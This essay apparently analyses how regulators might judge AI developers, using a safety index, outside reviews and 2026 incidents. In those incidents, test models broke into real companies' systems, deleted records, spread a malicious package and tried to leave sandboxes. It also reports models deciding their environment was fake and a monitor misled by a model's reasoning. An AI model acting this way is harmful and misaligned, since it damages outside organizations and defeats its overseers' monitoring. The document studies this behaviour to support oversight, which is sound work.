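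Openness is still useful to a regulator, who has to rely on what companies reveal, but the scores are less suitable for deciding which developers to admit. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth, so a program that admitted the top four would already have had to replace a member. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the seven reviewers behind a C broadly agreed or sharply disagreed.

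None of the nine companies earned higher than a D+ on existential safety, the index's term for preparing to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. A program that admitted only developers that met the reviewers' standards on this subject would probably have no members.

### What reviewers see inside a company

A regulator can put more weight on a practice when an outsider has checked it. METR does much of this checking. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before their release, and it has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. Its review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, published in October 2026, identified several new weaknesses.

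Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report for its first review of this kind, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The company argued that the risk of its models sabotaging its own or others' work was very low but not negligible. The reviewers had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and warned that their methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

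Access has improved since then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. They may be able to check claims that earlier reviewers had to accept. They can also create a security risk, because an attacker might target the evaluator instead of the developer. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems. The key only gave access to models already open to the public, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

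Outside reviews are hard to compare across companies. Every company-specific review on METR's list of updates since the start of 2025 concerns Anthropic or OpenAI. Both gave METR access, and METR found weaknesses in both companies' monitoring systems. A regulator that only counted weaknesses would rank the two companies below a developer that had never allowed a review.

### Models that broke into real systems

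In 2026 several developers discovered that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic eventually found four incidents, which it analyzes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

All four occurred in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but an outside contractor had connected the test to the internet by mistake.

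| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database |
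| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real |

Neither Anthropic nor the organizations had noticed the first three incidents until Anthropic searched its records in July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, missed a fourth incident that happened in January. The company found it in August while gathering material for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

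In August, Meta disclosed a break-in by its Muse Spark model. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reports for CNN that the model exploited a security flaw in an unnamed company's systems. Irregular, the testing contractor, had again left internet access open by mistake, and it told Meta about the breach. Irregular said exactly the same problem had affected Anthropic.

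Google's case was the last to become public. Its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Gemini guessed login details for websites it took to be part of the exercise. Google confirmed the incidents in September after The Wall Street Journal reported them, and Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

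A regulator that recorded these cases as three separate failures would be counting much the same contractor's mistake three times. But the mistake doesn't explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online in a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had given it internet access on purpose. Developers are also responsible for how their models behave when a barrier fails.

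State reporting laws might not have revealed these cases. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and none of these companies has reported any injuries. Reporting deadlines of 15 days or 72 hours also cannot reveal an incident that nobody has noticed.

### Whether disclosure should count against a developer

The four developers with known break-ins also have the four highest scores in the AI Safety Index. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before any of the disclosures, so the incidents did not affect the grades. The overlap could mean that the index is a poor guide to safety. It could also arise because these companies build very capable models and put them through demanding tests, and because at least one of them searched its records for problems. The developers with failing grades may have had no incidents,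 or may not have looked for any.

Judging developers by the number of incidents they find rewards poor detection. Suppose one developer has four break-ins and finds three, while another has twelve and finds one. The second would look three times safer despite having three times as many break-ins. OSHA's reliance on self-reported injury rates creates a similar incentive.

The public record is unreliable even for a well-known incident. The OECD's database of AI incidents has two AI-generated entries for what appears to be the same breach by Meta. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports changes to another company's systems, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage.

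Developers also differ in how much they disclose. Anthropic published the number of transcripts it searched and the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, calls Meta's statement brief and vague, though Meta promised a full account after its investigation. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping quiet for months.

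A regulator should count an incident against the model and the safeguards that failed. It should judge the company separately on how quickly it found the problem, told the victims and explained the cause. Anthropic's four incidents look bad for its models and safeguards. The company's response looks better than Meta's or Google's, though Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest incident and began searching only after a competitor's announcement.

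Credit for disclosure needs limits. If full disclosure restored a developer's standing every time, the developer could keep having accidents with few consequences. When a developer discloses an accident, the regulator could waive the extra penalty for concealment but still require a fix before the next test of that kind.

A regulator should also wait before accepting a company's explanation of an incident. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models ignored or misread strong evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its first account was honest as far as anyone knows, but a regulator who accepted it would have blamed the contractor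 and stopped investigating.

### Whether a good record predicts the next model

Anthropic's tests suggest that a developer's past models are an uncertain guide to its next one. After the incidents, Anthropic simulated similar situations and ran older and newer models through them. In one simulation, a model could not solve the exercise without going outside its assigned target. The company measured how often each model took a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software. Another set of tests measured how often models tried to escape a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them.

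| Claude model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The same company made Mythos 5 and the four models at the top of the table, but a regulator who had seen those four models' results would not have expected Mythos 5's result of 82 percent. The choice of test also matters, since Opus 4.6 had the second-lowest rate of harmful actions but one of the highest rates of sandbox escape attempts.

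These percentages come from tests in which an automated tester tried to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic does not know how often similar situations arise outside its tests, so the percentages don't measure how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models is more informative than any single figure.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 before releasing it but found no sign of misbehavior this serious. None of the tests combined an impossible cybersecurity task with mixed clues about whether the environment was real. The company has now added such a test but expects that other gaps remain. It also looked in the model's training for the cause of its biased reasoning and found no single cause, so it cannot be sure that the next model won't have the same fault.

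Even if every model were equally risky, a clean record would be weak evidence of safety because developers make so few major releases. If each release had a 10 percent chance of a serious failure, a developer would still have about a 35 percent chance of getting through ten releases without one.

The results also give some reason to rely on a company's record. The newest models misbehaved much less than Mythos 5, and Anthropic's measure of biased reasoning has generally fallen over successive models. The company found that more training on good behavior reduced it further. A developer that can find a fault and train it out will probably be able to do so again in later models. Its record is better evidence of how it will respond to a problem than of whether its next model will have one.

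### Models that think they are being tested

A test is most useful when the model behaves as it would outside the test. In every run of the impossible exercise that included a severely harmful action, the model believed the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors.

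The models in these tests correctly believed the company was fake, which makes the results hard to interpret, because a model that attacks for that reason may be harmless in real life. But Mythos 5 gave the same reason when it attacked real systems. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

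A model that recognizes a test could also behave better than usual, which would make it look safer than it is. The regulator would have trouble detecting this, because a model's written reasoning does not always include everything that affects its behavior. Anthropic cites evidence of such omissions from its Mythos 5 system card, the testing report it published with the model. Anthropic's later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 still sometimes reason in a biased way, though less often than older models.

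Written reasoning can mislead monitors as well. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the Mythos 5 attack. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because it took the model's claims of a simulation to mean that nothing was at stake. It flagged about half once Anthropic removed the reasoning. An entry test that checked only whether a company monitors its models would have missed this weakness.

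### The best evidence for trust

The strongest evidence in a developer's favor is conduct that requires a sacrifice and that a careless company would be unlikely to copy. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve security and alignment first. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety-related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

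The delay put Anthropic at a significant competitive disadvantage, since by Amodei's account American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That makes it stronger evidence of care than a signature on a code. Anthropic had already weakened its written pledge to pause, so a regulator that looked only at its framework would have expected less caution than the company then showed.

However, outsiders can't easily tell how much a developer gave up by delaying. A developer might announce a pause for safety when it was also short of computing power, or make up the time later. The embedded evaluators could help by checking what work stopped and whether the company met its new standard before training resumed. The delay's effect on risk may also be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026)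 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Letting outsiders investigate a failure carries a different kind of risk, because the company cannot control what they find. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. A developer with something worse to hide would take a considerable risk by agreeing to these terms.

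The repairs are also good evidence, and a regulator can check many of them directly. Anthropic says it has added monitors that can block an escape attempt as it happens, made its test environments more secure, and set requirements for contractors that run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. In its tests, the new monitors reliably caught the behavior seen in the incidents. FDA's appraisers valued this sort of example in the precertification pilot. But so far Anthropic has designed the tests, run them and reported the results itself. A regulator could have another evaluator repeat them on the next model, using scenarios the company has not seen.
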